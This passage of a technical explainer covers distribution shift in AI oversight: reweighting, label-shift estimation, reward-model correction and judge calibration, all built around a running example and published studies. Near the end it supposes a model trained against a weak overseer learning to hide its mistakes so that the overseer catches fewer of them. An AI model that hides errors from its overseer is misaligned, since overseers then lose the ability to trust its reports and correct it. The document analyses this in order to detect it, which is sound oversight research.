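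If η_u equals η_ℓ and the teacher labels enough examples, the student beats its teacher. If the two shares differ, the student may not beat its teacher even with unlimited examples. Liu, Dong and Lei give an example with η_ℓ = 0.4, η_u = 0.1, a balanced test set and no overlap between the group features. Write D for ‖μ_T‖² / σ_ξ². Without their common factor, the teacher's error is p_T + 0.01 D and the student's is 1 + 0.09 D, so the student does worse once D exceeds 12.5 (p_T − 1). The table takes p_T = 2, which puts the threshold at a ‖μ_T‖ of about 3.5 standard deviations (σ_ξ).

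| Distance between groups, in standard deviations | Teacher's error | Student's error, η_u = 0.4 | Student's error, η_u = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.04 | 1.00 | 1.36 |
| 4 | 2.16 | 1.00 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 2.36 | 1.00 | 4.24 |

However, the failure in this example depends on the simplifying assumption that the spread of the group features is the same for every mix. When two groups are far apart, a data set containing both is more spread out than either group alone, by η(1 − η) times the squared distance between them. A teacher trained on such a set has seen both groups, so its errors grow more slowly away from the average. For a student without group features, including this spread limits the second term to 0.09 / (0.4 × 0.6), or about 0.38, however far apart the groups are, so the student would always beat the teacher in this example. Its advantage would still shrink as the two mixes moved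 apart, so that prediction is more reliable than the predicted failure.

### Four image benchmarks

Liu, Dong and Lei tested the theory on four image collections. Waterbirds pairs birds with land or water backgrounds, BFFHQ pairs age with gender, ImageNet-9 pairs objects with backgrounds, and BG-COCO, which they built, pairs cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes. The minority group made up 5% of the original training data for Waterbirds and BG-COCO, 0.5% for BFFHQ and zero for ImageNet-9. They formed ten teacher–student pairs from five pretrained vision networks and trained only the final layer of each network. They measured the gain as the student's accuracy minus the teacher's on balanced test sets.

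When the teacher had learned from balanced data, raising the minority share in the student's data increased the gain, as one would expect, in 36 of the 40 combinations of model pair and data set.

When the teacher had learned from imbalanced data and the student's data had the same imbalance, the average gain was positive on all four collections. Making the student's data more balanced reduced the gain in 32 of the 40 combinations. The teacher's accuracy was fixed, so a smaller gain means the student became less accurate on a balanced test. The gain in the worst group's accuracy also fell in 22 of the 30 combinations where it could be measured.

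This result is a reason to be cautious about balancing the student's data by default. A new mix can contain more of the cases that the teacher labels badly, and the student then learns from those labels. But the result comes from small image classification tasks in which the shares were set by hand and only the final layer could adapt.

### Retraining on confident cases

Their remedy adds a second round of training. After the usual weak-to-strong training, the developer ranks the teacher-labelled examples by the student's confidence, keeps the most confident fraction, and retrains on those with a loss that is more forgiving of wrong labels:

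loss = (1 − P^q) / q,

where P is the probability the student gives to the teacher's label and q is between 0 and 1. As q approaches zero, this becomes the usual cross-entropy loss, −log P, which grows without limit when the student confidently rejects a label. With q = 0.7, the loss can't exceed about 1.4, so a few wrong labels have less influence.

The remedy improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean improvement, as a percentage of the earlier accuracy, was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Worst-group accuracy rose by 21.1%, 3.8% and 7.7% on the first three datasets. On Waterbirds, the remedy also helped more than the confidence loss that Burns and colleagues introduced.

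With an imbalanced teacher and balanced student data, most of the benefit came from selecting examples. Training on all of them lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 points, while replacing the special loss with cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1 point. In the plotted cases, nearly all the examples the student was confident about came from the majority group and had correct labels. Selection therefore moved the student's mix back towards the teacher's without group labels.

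In the running example, the same filter would probably keep mostly routine questions. This would remove many bad labels but could leave few long tasks for the student to learn from. The developer would also need some correctly labelled cases to choose the kept fraction and q, and should include enough long tasks among them to notice any harm.

### Which mix to reweight towards

These results suggest weighting the student's data to match the mix the teacher learned from, whereas label-shift correction usually weights old data to match the live mix. In the running example, each live query gets a weight of either 2 or 1/3. The effective sample size is then 60% of the number of live queries, which is a small loss if they are plentiful.

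Under the formulas, the best mix for the student's data can be even further from the live mix than the teacher's is. If the student's group features reproduce a fifth of the teacher's gap between the groups, so that Ξ μ_S = 0.2 μ_T, the two parts of the student's second term cancel at η_u = (0.2 − 0.2 × 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.1. The best share of long tasks in the student's data would then be 10%, compared with 20% in the teacher's training data and 60% in live queries.

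This advice depends on why the teacher makes mistakes. In the theory, the teacher would do well on both groups if it had enough labels, and the student can learn everything it needs from either group. But a weak overseer may miss half the wrong answers on long tasks because it can't follow them, and a student trained mostly on routine questions may never learn to do long tasks. Reducing the share of long tasks would then give the student cleaner labels on average but less practice on the tasks it most needs to practice.

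Reweighting live queries also requires knowing which are long. Even if the developer discarded every query that the situation classifier labels "long", a quarter of the remaining queries would still be long tasks, so hard labels alone can't reduce their share to the reference 20%.

Reweighting the overseer's own training data avoids this problem if people have already recorded the situation of each reference case. In the formulas, it makes the overseer's training mix, the student's mix and the live mix match, so both penalties for changing the mix disappear. But the weights halve the effective size of the reference set, which roughly doubles the penalty for noisy labels. Collecting more labelled long tasks would be better than giving the existing 200 more weight, and would also show whether the overseer can learn to judge long tasks at all.

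### Learning which of several overseers to trust

Weak-to-strong training can also fail when the class shares stay the same but the inputs change. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained a weak model on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs corrupted in 19 different ways. The strong model trained on those labels did worse than the weak model on 11 of the 19 corruptions.

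Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak models and learns how much weight to give each one's labels. It starts with equal weights and trains the student only on examples where all the weak models agree. It then alternates between updating the student and updating the weights to reduce the gap between the student's predictions and the weighted average of the weak labels. The most accurate weak model usually ended up with the highest weight, even though training used no ground-truth labels.

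They tested RAVEN on wildlife photographs from new cameras, tissue images from new hospitals and satellite images from later years. On average, a student with one weak teacher recovered only 2% of the performance gap defined earlier. With three teachers, weighting them equally recovered 10% and RAVEN recovered 16%, a large relative improvement that still leaves most of the gap. On ImageNet photographs without a shift, a student with one weak teacher recovered about 61%.

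One of their language tests is closer to AI oversight. Weak models trained to judge which answer was more helpful had to judge which was more harmless. A student with one teacher recovered 22% of the gap, and RAVEN recovered 59%. When the weak models were trained on harmlessness from the start, a student with one teacher recovered 23%. The shifted test used three times as many training examples, so the 22% and 23% aren't quite comparable, but they suggest that some changes of task reduce the student's performance only slightly.

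RAVEN gives each weak model a single weight that applies to its labels on every case, whereas a shift weight makes every case in a situation count for more or less. Suppose the running example had a second overseer that was 85% accurate on routine questions and 80% accurate on long tasks. The first overseer would be better on the reference mix, at 90% against 84%, but the second would be better on the live mix, at 82% against 80%. A method that gives each overseer a single weight could at best learn to favour the second on every case.

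Using the first overseer for routine questions and the second for long tasks would give 86%, or about 84% if the imperfect situation classifier chose between them. Jeon and colleagues tried a separate weight for every combination of model and example, but this worked less well than one weight per model, which they attributed to the difficulty of optimising so many weights. Giving each overseer one weight per situation would be a compromise and would need only four weights in this example.

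Jeon and colleagues warn that a student learning weights from agreement may, early in training, favour whichever weak model is most like itself, so they start with easy examples. Starting with easy examples doesn't help if every overseer misses the same wrong answers on long tasks. The overseers would then all give those answers the same wrong label, and no combination of weights would recover the correct one.

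### The variance of importance-weighted training

Importance-weighted training applies the shift weights to each training example's loss, so the developer would minimise

(1/n) Σ w(zᵢ) × loss on example i,

in which the running example's 200 long tasks carry 60% of the total weight. The trained model therefore depends heavily on which 200 the developer happened to collect.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, show that the full weights are usually too strong for a limited data set. They analyse a linear regression in which two groups have the same slopes but different average outcomes, while the model has a single intercept. Write s_ref and s_live for one group's share in the training data and on the target mix. The share that minimises expected error on the target mix is approximately

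s* = (s_live + r s_ref) / (1 + r), where r = σ² (d + 1) / [n a² s_ref (1 − s_ref)].

Here n is the number of training examples, d the number of features, σ² the noise in the outcomes and a the difference between the two groups' averages. The best share moves toward the original mix as the number of features or the noise increases, and toward the live mix as the amount of data or the difference between the groups increases.

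Suppose d is 50 and both σ and a are 1. With shares of 20% and 60%, the best training share of long tasks is 39% for 300 examples, 50% for 1,000 and 59% for 10,000. At 1,000 examples, the best weights are therefore about 0.6 and 2.5 instead of 0.5 and 3. This is the same kind of partial correction that Azizzadenesheli and colleagues use, with λ = 1 / (1 + r). They shrink the weights mainly because the mix is uncertain, but here shrinking helps even when the developer knows the mix exactly.

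For neural networks, Holstege and colleagues choose the weights to reduce the loss on a validation set, which they weight fully towards the target mix. They added this step to five existing methods on two image collections and one text collection, retraining only the last layer. The measure they were optimising improved significantly, at the 10% level, in 12 of 15 cases. The improvement exceeded one percentage point in only five cases, and the largest was 5.6 points, on the smallest data set, where the minority groups were tiny. Splitting off a validation set also uses up labelled examples, and the benefit shrank when they cut the second image collection to 5% of its size.

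### Why weights can fade in large networks

Holstege and colleagues cite two earlier papers, by Byrd and Lipton and by Xu and colleagues, for the finding that weights noticeably affect deep networks only with enough regularisation, meaning limits on how closely the network fits its training data. For example, a network large enough to fit every training example can bring every loss close to zero, which makes their weighted sum close to zero whatever the weights are. The weights matter only when the network can't fit every example at once and has to trade some off against others.

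If a large student fits all of the overseer's weak labels, it also memorises the overseer's mistakes, and changing the weights on the training examples does little to correct that. Stopping training early or training only the final layer would give these weights more influence and make wrong labels harder to memorise.

The developer can also discard examples from the overrepresented situation. To match the reference set to the live mix, the developer would keep all 200 long tasks and about 133 of the 800 routine questions. Because this changes the data itself, the effect remains even if the network fits every example. But it leaves about 333 cases, fewer than the effective 500 that weighting would leave, and it adds no long tasks.

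### Reward models and a changing policy

Training a language model against a reward model changes the distribution of answers that the reward model scores. Usually, people compare pairs of answers from an initial language model, and the developer trains a reward model on those comparisons. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to train the language model, called the policy, to get higher scores. As the policy changes, its answers become less like those the reward model was trained on, and the scores can keep rising while the answers get worse.

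Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reweight the old comparisons to match the current policy's answers. They don't have to estimate the weights from unlabelled data, because both policies assign a known probability to any answer. If π₁ is the initial policy, π the current one, and a and b the two answers to prompt x, the weight on the pair is

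w = π(a|x) π(b|x) / [π₁(a|x) π₁(b|x)].

This corrects for covariate shift, since the answers change but people's preferences between any two given answers don't. It can't correct for a change in the prompts, such as users sending more long tasks, because the probability of the prompt cancels out of the weights.

The weights can become very large because an answer's probability is a product over all its tokens. If the current policy makes every token in two 50-token answers 10% more likely, the pair gets a weight of about 14,000. Ackermann and colleagues prove an error bound for the retrained reward model that is proportional to the largest weight. In the language experiments, they therefore mix the two policies' probabilities to limit the ratio to 10, then raise the weights to the power 0.001 to dampen them.

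They retrained the reward model every 100,000 training samples, using the same human or simulated comparisons each time. At each retraining, they also reset part of the learning algorithm and made the latest policy the reference for the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from moving too far from the reference. The reference is normally the initial policy. They used a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table gives win rates against the reference answers in each data set.

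| Task and model | Standard reinforcement learning | Corrected, two rounds | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 71.4% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 87.7% | 89.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 63.4% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 78.6% | 79.8% |
| Chat, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 25.3% | 24.5% |
| Chat, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 68.5% | 69.5% |

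The standard algorithm was PPO (proximal policy optimisation), except for the largest model, which used a related method. The first row averages three runs, and the others report one run each. The full method clearly beats standard training on summaries, but a separate test of its parts raises doubts about how much the weights contribute.

In that test, with one run per method, PPO won 59.6% of comparisons. Changing only the reference for the KL penalty raised this to 67.5%, without retraining the reward model. The full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. The new penalty accounts for 7.9 of the 9 points gained with two rounds. The remaining 1.1 points are well within the variation between runs, since the win rates in the three-run experiment had standard deviations of 1.7 to 2.9 points. The 4.2-point gain of three rounds over the penalty change alone is more promising,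 but one run isn't enough to be confident in it.

The damping also leaves the weights nearly equal. With the exponent of 0.001 and the limit of 10, no pair can have a weight above 1.003. A pair that is 10²⁰ times less likely under the current policy than under the initial one still gets a weight of about 0.96. Stronger weighting didn't consistently help. Without the limit, exponents of 0.001, 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 gave win rates of 74.3%, 70.0%, 74.3% and 72.2%, respectively.

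Retraining could help even without the weights, because a new reward model may make different mistakes from the old one, so the policy can't keep exploiting the same ones. Retraining the reward model with all weights equal and everything else unchanged would test this, but Ackermann and colleagues report no such run. Their clearest evidence that the weights help comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions and a tiny reward model, where they used the weights without damping. Each retraining made the reward model more accurate near the current policy, and the policy got close to the best possible result.

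The difference between the toy problem and the language experiments fits the earlier point about fading weights. A reward model with four hidden units can't be accurate on every input, so the weights determine where it is accurate. A reward model with a billion parameters doesn't have to give up as much accuracy on some inputs to gain it on others.

### Adapting a reward model without estimating the mix

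*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) adapts a reward model to unlabelled data by changing the model's features instead of weighting its training examples. The method, DIAL, trains the reward model on labelled preferences from one domain. At the same time, a second part of the network measures the distance between that domain's embeddings and those of the unlabelled domain, and the language model learns to make the two sets indistinguishable.

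DIAL raised accuracy from 0.62 to 0.66 when transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from 0.67 to 0.70 from formal to noisy internet text. In the test most like the move from routine to long tasks, it learned from short fragments of argument and scored full student essays. Its rank correlation with human scores rose from 0.51 to 0.56, about the same as with two simpler methods. A reward model trained on labelled essays reached 0.86, so adaptation closed only a small part of the gap.

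Aligning features also misplaces queries when the mix changes. In the running example, 80% of reference queries are routine but only 40% of live ones are. If a network makes the two sets of embeddings look identical, it has to place at least 40% of live queries, all of them long, where the reference set has routine questions. The model would then reward answers to these long queries based on what it learned about routine answers. Weighting the reference set to match the live mix before aligning would keep the network from having to do this, and a label-shift estimator could supply the weights.

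### What remains to be tested

These experiments test separate parts of the process a developer would need. Liu, Dong and Lei set the group shares themselves, Holstege and colleagues assume the target shares are known, and Ackermann and colleagues calculate their weights from known probabilities. Jeon and colleagues learn weights for teachers instead of situations, and Wu and Choudhury don't use weights. None of them estimates a live mix from unlabelled queries, retrains a weak overseer to suit it, and then measures a stronger model trained on the new verdicts.

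Errors in the estimated mix may not be the hardest part of such an experiment. The earlier standard error of 3.4 points for the live share of long tasks gives the weight of 3 a standard error of only about 0.17, but under the regression formula above, that weight should be reduced by 0.5 even when the mix is known exactly.

A useful experiment would retrain the overseer with equal, true and estimated weights, using the same number of labelled cases and training steps each time. Comparing equal with true weights would show whether reweighting helps, and comparing true with estimated weights would show how much estimation error reduces accuracy. The results should include the student's accuracy in each situation as well as on average, because a student that learned mainly from routine questions could do well on average while failing on long tasks.

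## Failure when behaviour within a situation changes

Every correction so far assumes that queries within a situation look as they did in the reference set and that the overseer judges them as accurately as before. If either changes, or if live queries come from a situation missing from the reference set, the formulas still return ordinary-looking numbers. The table shows this in the running example, assuming unlimited data so that none of the errors come from noise. Each predicted accuracy is the average of the old accuracies, 95% and 70%, weighted by the estimated mix.

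| What has changed | True share of long tasks | Estimated share | Overseer's true accuracy | Predicted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine questions look like long tasks | 20% | 66% | 90% | 79% |
| The overseer is worse at long tasks | 60% | 60% | 68% | 80% |
| 20% of queries are new and look long | 16% | 39% | 82% | 85% |
| 20% of queries are new and look routine | 16% | 16% | 82% | 91% |

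### Routine questions that start to look long

The first row extends the earlier case of wordier routine questions. The mix is still 80% routine and 20% long, but the classifier now labels 50% of routine questions "long". It therefore labels 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 56% of live queries "long", and inverting the confusion matrix gives an estimated long-task share of (0.56 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 66%. If the overseer judges the wordier questions as well as before, its accuracy is still 90%, and a developer who did nothing would have the right figure. The correction replaces that figure with a wrong one and gives each long task a weight of 3.3 in any retraining, when the correct weight is 1.

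The opposite drift is more dangerous. Suppose long tasks actually rise to 60% of queries, but users describe them so briefly that the classifier recognises only 30% of them. It labels 22% of queries "long", so the developer estimates the share of long tasks at 17% and predicts an accuracy of 91%, when the true figure is 80%.

Both errors come from one step in the derivation. Lipton and colleagues replace the classifier's live rates q(ẑ|z) with its reference rates p(ẑ|z), which is valid only under label shift. Write C for the reference confusion matrix and C′ for the live one. The live label shares are C′q, so inverting C gives

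q̂ = C⁻¹ C′ q, with a bias of q̂ − q = C⁻¹ (C′ − C) q.

For two situations, let s be the true share of long tasks, and let d_R and d_L be the changes in how often the classifier labels routine and long queries "long". The error in the estimated share of long tasks is then

[(1 − s) d_R + s d_L] / 0.70.

In the first row this is 0.8 × 0.40 / 0.70, or 46 percentage points. The sample size doesn't appear in the formula, so more live queries make the estimate more precise but don't reduce this error. The denominator is the difference between the classifier's two reference rates, so a weak classifier magnifies drift as well as noise. The earlier classifier labels 50% of long tasks and 40% of routine questions "long", so a one-point change in the routine rate would move its estimate by eight points.

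EM makes the same mistake with hard labels, where it gives the same answer as the inverse. With graded scores, it picks the mix whose predicted scores are closest to the live ones by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one distribution fits another. That can help a little. Suppose we use the version of the classifier that marks its labels "sure" or "unsure", and the extra "long" labels on routine questions are all unsure. EM then estimates 61% instead of 66%. Lecestre proves that the squared error of maximum likelihood is at most a constant times the largest squared Hellinger distance between a situation's assumed and actual distributions, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. The Hellinger distance runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Small drifts therefore cause limited errors, but the constant can be large. In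 the first row, the squared distance for routine questions is only about 0.11.

Kernel matching projects the drift onto the line between the two situations' averages. Write μ_R and μ_L for those averages and Δ for the amount by which the drift moves the live average. The error is

(μ_L − μ_R) · Δ / ‖μ_L − μ_R‖².

Drift at right angles to the line does not harm the estimate. In the earlier example with two features, the classifier's label and whether the user attached a file, suppose only the labels drift. Then Δ is (0.32, 0), and the estimate is 54%. The attachment feature brings the estimate closer to the true value because it hasn't drifted. It no longer does this if people who write longer questions also attach more files.

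### An overseer that gets worse at long tasks

In the second row, every estimator gets the mix right, but the prediction is still 12 points too high. The error is the live share of each situation times the fall in accuracy there, which here is 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12.

The fall from 70% to 50% is worse than it sounds. Half of the answers to long tasks are wrong, so an accuracy of 50% means that the overseer flags right and wrong answers equally often. Suppose it still passes 90% of right answers but now catches only 10% of wrong ones. Its flag rate on long tasks drops from 30% to 10%. The Rogan–Gladen correction by situation, which was the only method in the earlier comparison to give the correct 34%, now gives

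(0.10 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0

for long tasks. The developer would report that 4% of all live answers are wrong, when 34% are. Among the answers that the overseer passes, 31% are wrong, up from 20%. The overall flag rate has halved, from 23.6% to 11.6%, which a developer might easily mistake for an improvement in the stronger model.

### Why unlabelled queries cannot reveal the change

No cleverer use of the unlabelled queries would solve this in general. To see why, take 100 long tasks and compare two cases.

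In case A, the overseer flags 30 answers, of which 25 are wrong, and passes 70, of which 25 are wrong and 45 are right. Its accuracy on long tasks is 70%, and its overall live accuracy is 80%.

In case B, users send the same queries, the stronger model gives the same answers, and the overseer gives the same verdicts. But the developer has tightened the standard for a correct answer, so 20 of the 45 right answers that the overseer passed now count as wrong. The overseer's accuracy is now 50% on long tasks and 68% overall.

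A procedure that uses only the reference set and the unlabelled live queries has the same inputs in both cases, so it returns the same estimate e. Since |e − 0.80| + |e − 0.68| is at least 0.12, the estimate is wrong by at least 6 points in at least one case. Neither a larger sample nor a better classifier helps, because everything the developer can observe is the same in both cases. If the procedure uses random numbers, its estimates have the same distribution in both cases, so the same bound applies to its average error.

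The more the standard could change, the wider the gap between the cases can be. If every verdict could be reversed, accuracy could be 80% or 20%, and the safest guess, 50%, would be off by 30 percentage points either way. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses the same construction for a judge's stated probabilities. Identical-looking answers are right a quarter of the time in one case and three quarters in the other, so any probability fitted without new labels is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

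Despite this proof, a developer can still bound the error if they can justify assuming a limit on the share of queries whose correct verdict has changed. If that share is at most 5%, for example, accuracy on the same queries can have changed by at most five percentage points.

### A situation that the reference set lacks

The last two rows of the table add a new situation, say tasks in which several agents work together. These tasks make up 20% of live queries. The rest keep the old mix, so 64% of all live queries are routine and 16% are long. The overseer is right half the time on the new tasks.

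The classifier has no label for them. If a share r of queries is new, q is the mix among the others, and the classifier's labels on the new queries have shares c₀, then inverting the matrix gives

q̂ = (1 − r) q + r C⁻¹ c₀.

If the classifier labels 90% of the new tasks "long", each counts as (0.90 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 1.14 long tasks, and the estimated share of long tasks is 39%. This does little harm here because the overseer is also weak on long tasks. But if the classifier treats the new tasks like routine questions, the developer will conclude that traffic has become easier and predict 91% accuracy, when it has fallen to 82%. EM with hard labels gives the same two answers. Ordinary kernel matching must also divide the new queries among the old situations, while the soft version described earlier can leave them unassigned if they look different enough.

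Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, ask when a developer could recover the whole mix, including the share of tasks from a new situation, if the known situations still look the same. Even then, recovery requires that some kinds of query never occur in the new situation, and that those queries are enough to tell the known situations apart. Suppose 20% of live tasks are new, and a quarter of those look exactly like routine questions. The live data would fit equally well if those lookalikes were routine and only 15% of tasks were new.

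That condition is necessary but not sufficient. Either of two stronger conditions is sufficient. The first is that each known situation has some queries that occur in no other situation, old or new. The second is that the new situation has no overlap with the old ones, and the old ones have linearly independent distributions. *Semiparametric Learning from Open-Set Label Shift Data*, a 2025 statistical treatment of the problem, gives an example from ecology of the simplest version, with one known class, in which ecologists have confirmed sightings of a species and an unlabelled survey of a region where it may or may not live.

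Estimating each known situation's share separately and calling the remainder new makes the remainder far too small, because the errors add up across situations. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton's method, PULSE, first estimates the mix among the known situations and resamples the reference set to match. It then estimates how much of the live data this resampled set could account for, and treats the rest as new. On seven data sets of images, text and biological measurements, PULSE was 10 to 25% more accurate than earlier methods for handling new classes.

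The overseer's accuracy in new situations is still unknown, as it is for the unassigned queries in soft kernel matching, so its overall accuracy could be anywhere from 72% to 92%. The known situations may also change at the same time, as they probably would after a new release of the stronger model. *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift* (2025) shows that the conditions for recovering the mix under label shift are no longer enough in that case.

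### Judges whose error rates depend on the model they judge

Fiedler measured how much a real judge's error rates change, using two judges (Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B) to compare two models (Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B). The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The judges read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. Fiedler used a third of the questions to measure the judges' error rates and the rest as a test. In the main analysis, Fiedler measured the error rates on Qwen's answers alone, treating Qwen as the existing model and Gemma 3 as a new one with no labelled answers.

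In biology, Mistral Large passed 99% of Qwen's right answers but only 75% of Gemma 3's. Gemma 3 was the better model by 4.8 percentage points, but the uncorrected verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen correction with Qwen's error rates put it 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49. Using Qwen's error rates for both models therefore more than doubled the error and gave an interval that wrongly ruled out a Gemma 3 lead. With separate error rates for each model, the interval included the true difference but ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

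The borrowed correction was inaccurate even in mathematics, the less problematic subject. The models' true accuracies were 0.3 points apart, and the judges' overall ability to separate right from wrong answers did not differ clearly between the two models. The correction still put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero.

Fiedler derives a formula for the resulting bias in the estimated share of right answers:

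bias = (share right × change in pass rate − share wrong × change in catch rate) / (catch rate + pass rate − 1).

The changes are the new model's rates minus the old model's, and the denominator uses the old model's rates. On long tasks in the running example, the denominator is 0.40. If the overseer's catch rate fell only from 50% to 40%, the developer would estimate that 37.5% of answers to long tasks were wrong, when the true figure was 50%. Prediction-powered inference doesn't avoid this error. Fiedler proves that if it uses labels from another model and adjusts for the difference, it becomes the Rogan–Gladen formula.

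These results show that a judge's error rates can depend heavily on which model's answers it reads. They are weaker evidence about what happens as one model improves, because Gemma 3 and Qwen come from different developers. The clearest change in biology was also in the pass rate. The catch rate was slightly lower for Gemma 3 too, but the difference was within the margin of error for both judges.

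*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model in turn as a judge by treating its answers as the answer key for the other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. This effect was strongest for models from the same company or family as the judge. Each judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, and a weak overseer judging a stronger model is in the same position. The overseer counts a right answer as an error when it would have answered differently, so false alarms should become more common as the model's lead in accuracy grows.

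### Moving a judge's calibration to another domain

Afrin and Shihab tested a related shortcut, correcting a judge's stated probabilities in one domain and reusing the correction in another. They used thirteen judges and eight domains, including mathematics, code, summaries and general knowledge, with 40 answers per domain. For each pair of domains, they fitted the correction on 24 labelled answers from one and tested it on 24 from the other. This made 1,176 transfers, including repeats with a second model's answers.

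They scored the probabilities with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the probability and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if not). A lower score is better. The table covers the 448 transfers in their main experiment, which used eight small judges.

| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Transfers it made worse |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling from another domain | −0.147 | 13% |
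| Platt scaling from another domain | −0.052 | 34% |
| Platt scaling, then EM for label shift | +0.023 | 49% |
| Temperature scaling on 16 labels from the new domain | −0.171 | 9% |

Platt scaling adjusts the scores with a slope and a constant. The constant helps estimate a mix, but it also depends on how often answers were right in the old domain, which is probably why it transferred badly. The EM step treats the correct verdict as the label, and it was the only method that made the probabilities worse on average.

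EM worked when its assumption held. In a simulation, Afrin and Shihab lowered the share of right answers by 25 points without changing how the judge scored right and wrong ones. EM reduced the Brier score from 0.233 to 0.214, and weights based on the true shares reduced it to 0.173. When they instead reversed the relation between scores and correctness, the Brier score stayed at about 0.31 for every method. They conclude that real domain changes are not label shift. That is probably right, but EM had only 16 unlabelled scores in each real transfer, so noise must explain some of the harm.

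The judges were also poor. Their uncorrected probabilities had an average Brier score of 0.414, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time, so crude corrections could improve them a lot. Four better judges with 7 to 9 billion parameters had less room to improve, and Platt scaling from another domain made their probabilities worse in 55% of transfers. It also worsened the probabilities of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the one frontier model in the study.

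Reweighting by question text had no effect. A simple classifier could tell the two domains apart almost perfectly, so the old domain contained hardly any questions like the new ones, which is the missing-situation problem again.

A judge that does well in one domain may not do well in another. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) compared 21 judges on three benchmarks, and some moved by as many as 14 places in the ranking between benchmarks.

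A biology study can be relevant here because it separates a change of cell line from a change over time. In *Learning Stable Predictors from Weak Supervision under Distribution Shift*, Shoeibi, Hossain and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict an indirect measure of how strongly a gene-silencing tool had worked. They call a change in the relation between inputs and such weak labels "supervision drift". A simple linear model's predictions had a rank correlation with the labels of 0.44 in the same cells on the same day, 0.40 when the model was trained on a different cell line, and 0.01 when it was tested five days later.

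However, those figures depend on how the labels were built. When Shoeibi and colleagues rebuilt the labels so that no test item contributed to its own label, the correlations became 0.21, −0.21 and 0.06, so the transfer between cell lines had failed as well. The labels are also the difference between the day-7 and day-2 measurements, so some of their correlation with day-2 inputs comes from the subtraction itself. The study illustrates the problem but gives little evidence of how common it is.

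### Why oversight makes these failures likely

A model trained on an overseer's verdicts changes in response to them, unlike a clinic's X-rays, which don't change in response to the program that reads them. Training penalises the wrong answers that the overseer catches and rewards the ones it misses, so the model's remaining mistakes are increasingly of the kind the overseer misses.

Suppose that, out of 100 long tasks, the stronger model gets 50 wrong and the overseer catches 25 of those mistakes. Training then fixes 20 of the 25 that the overseer catches and none of the others. The model now gets 30 wrong, but the overseer catches only 5 of them, so its catch rate has fallen from 50% to 17% though the overseer hasn't changed. It still flags 10% of the right answers, or 7 of 70, which makes 12 flags in all. Using the overseer's old error rates, the developer would calculate that (0.12 −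 0.10) / 0.40 = 5% of answers to long tasks are wrong, when 30% are.

The overseer's accuracy on long tasks falls only from 70% to 68%, so it would hardly show the problem. A developer who rechecked accuracy on new labels, but not the catch rate, could conclude that the old calibration still held.

It would be worse if the model learned to hide some mistakes instead of fixing them. If half of those 20 mistakes became ones the overseer misses, 40 answers would be wrong and the corrected estimate would be 2.5%. Of the answers the overseer passes, 39% would be wrong, up from 36% before training.

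These numbers are invented, and the studies above don't measure how fast this happens in practice. But a change in this direction is hard to avoid when the same overseer both trains and evaluates the model. An overseer used only for evaluation has less influence on which mistakes the model makes, but its error rates may still change with each release, as they did between Gemma 3 and Qwen.

### When label shift is still a useful approximation

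The label shift assumption never holds exactly, even in medicine. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023) point out in *RLSbench* that during the COVID-19 epidemic, the share of positive cases changed along with treatments, patients' ages and the virus itself. To measure how much such changes matter, they used 14 data sets of images, tables and text. In each, the test data differed from the training data in a realistic way, such as coming from another hospital or a later year. They also resampled the test classes to change the mix by varying amounts, which gave 560 pairs of training and test sets, and trained more than 30,000 models on them.

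One correction tested was the simple one described earlier, which estimates the new mix as if label shift held and reweights the classifier's outputs to match. It clearly improved accuracy when the mix changed a lot. When the mix changed little or not at all, it made no real difference for most methods and slightly hurt a few. Combined with balancing the classes during training, it often added 2 to 10 percentage points under large changes and moved accuracy by less than half a point when the mix was stable. On the one text collection, online comments labelled for toxicity, reweighting an ordinary classifier beat all the more elaborate methods.

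The bias formula explains this pattern, because the error from ignoring a new mix depends directly on how far the mix has moved, whereas the error from drift does not. For example, the classifier might start to label queries "long" slightly too often, at 15% of routine questions and 85% of long tasks. If the true share of long tasks is 60%, the estimate is 67%, and the predicted accuracy is 78% instead of 80%, compared with 90% without any correction. But if the mix hasn't changed, the estimate is 27% instead of 20%, and the correction lowers an accurate prediction of 90% to 88%.

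In general, the estimated mix is closer to the truth than the old one as long as drift moves the share of queries labelled "long" by less than the change in the mix does. A rise from 20% to 60% long tasks moves that share by 28 percentage points, so the estimate is still better than the old mix even with a lot of drift. A rise from 20% to 25% moves it by only 3.5 points, so a small amount of drift can make the estimate worse.

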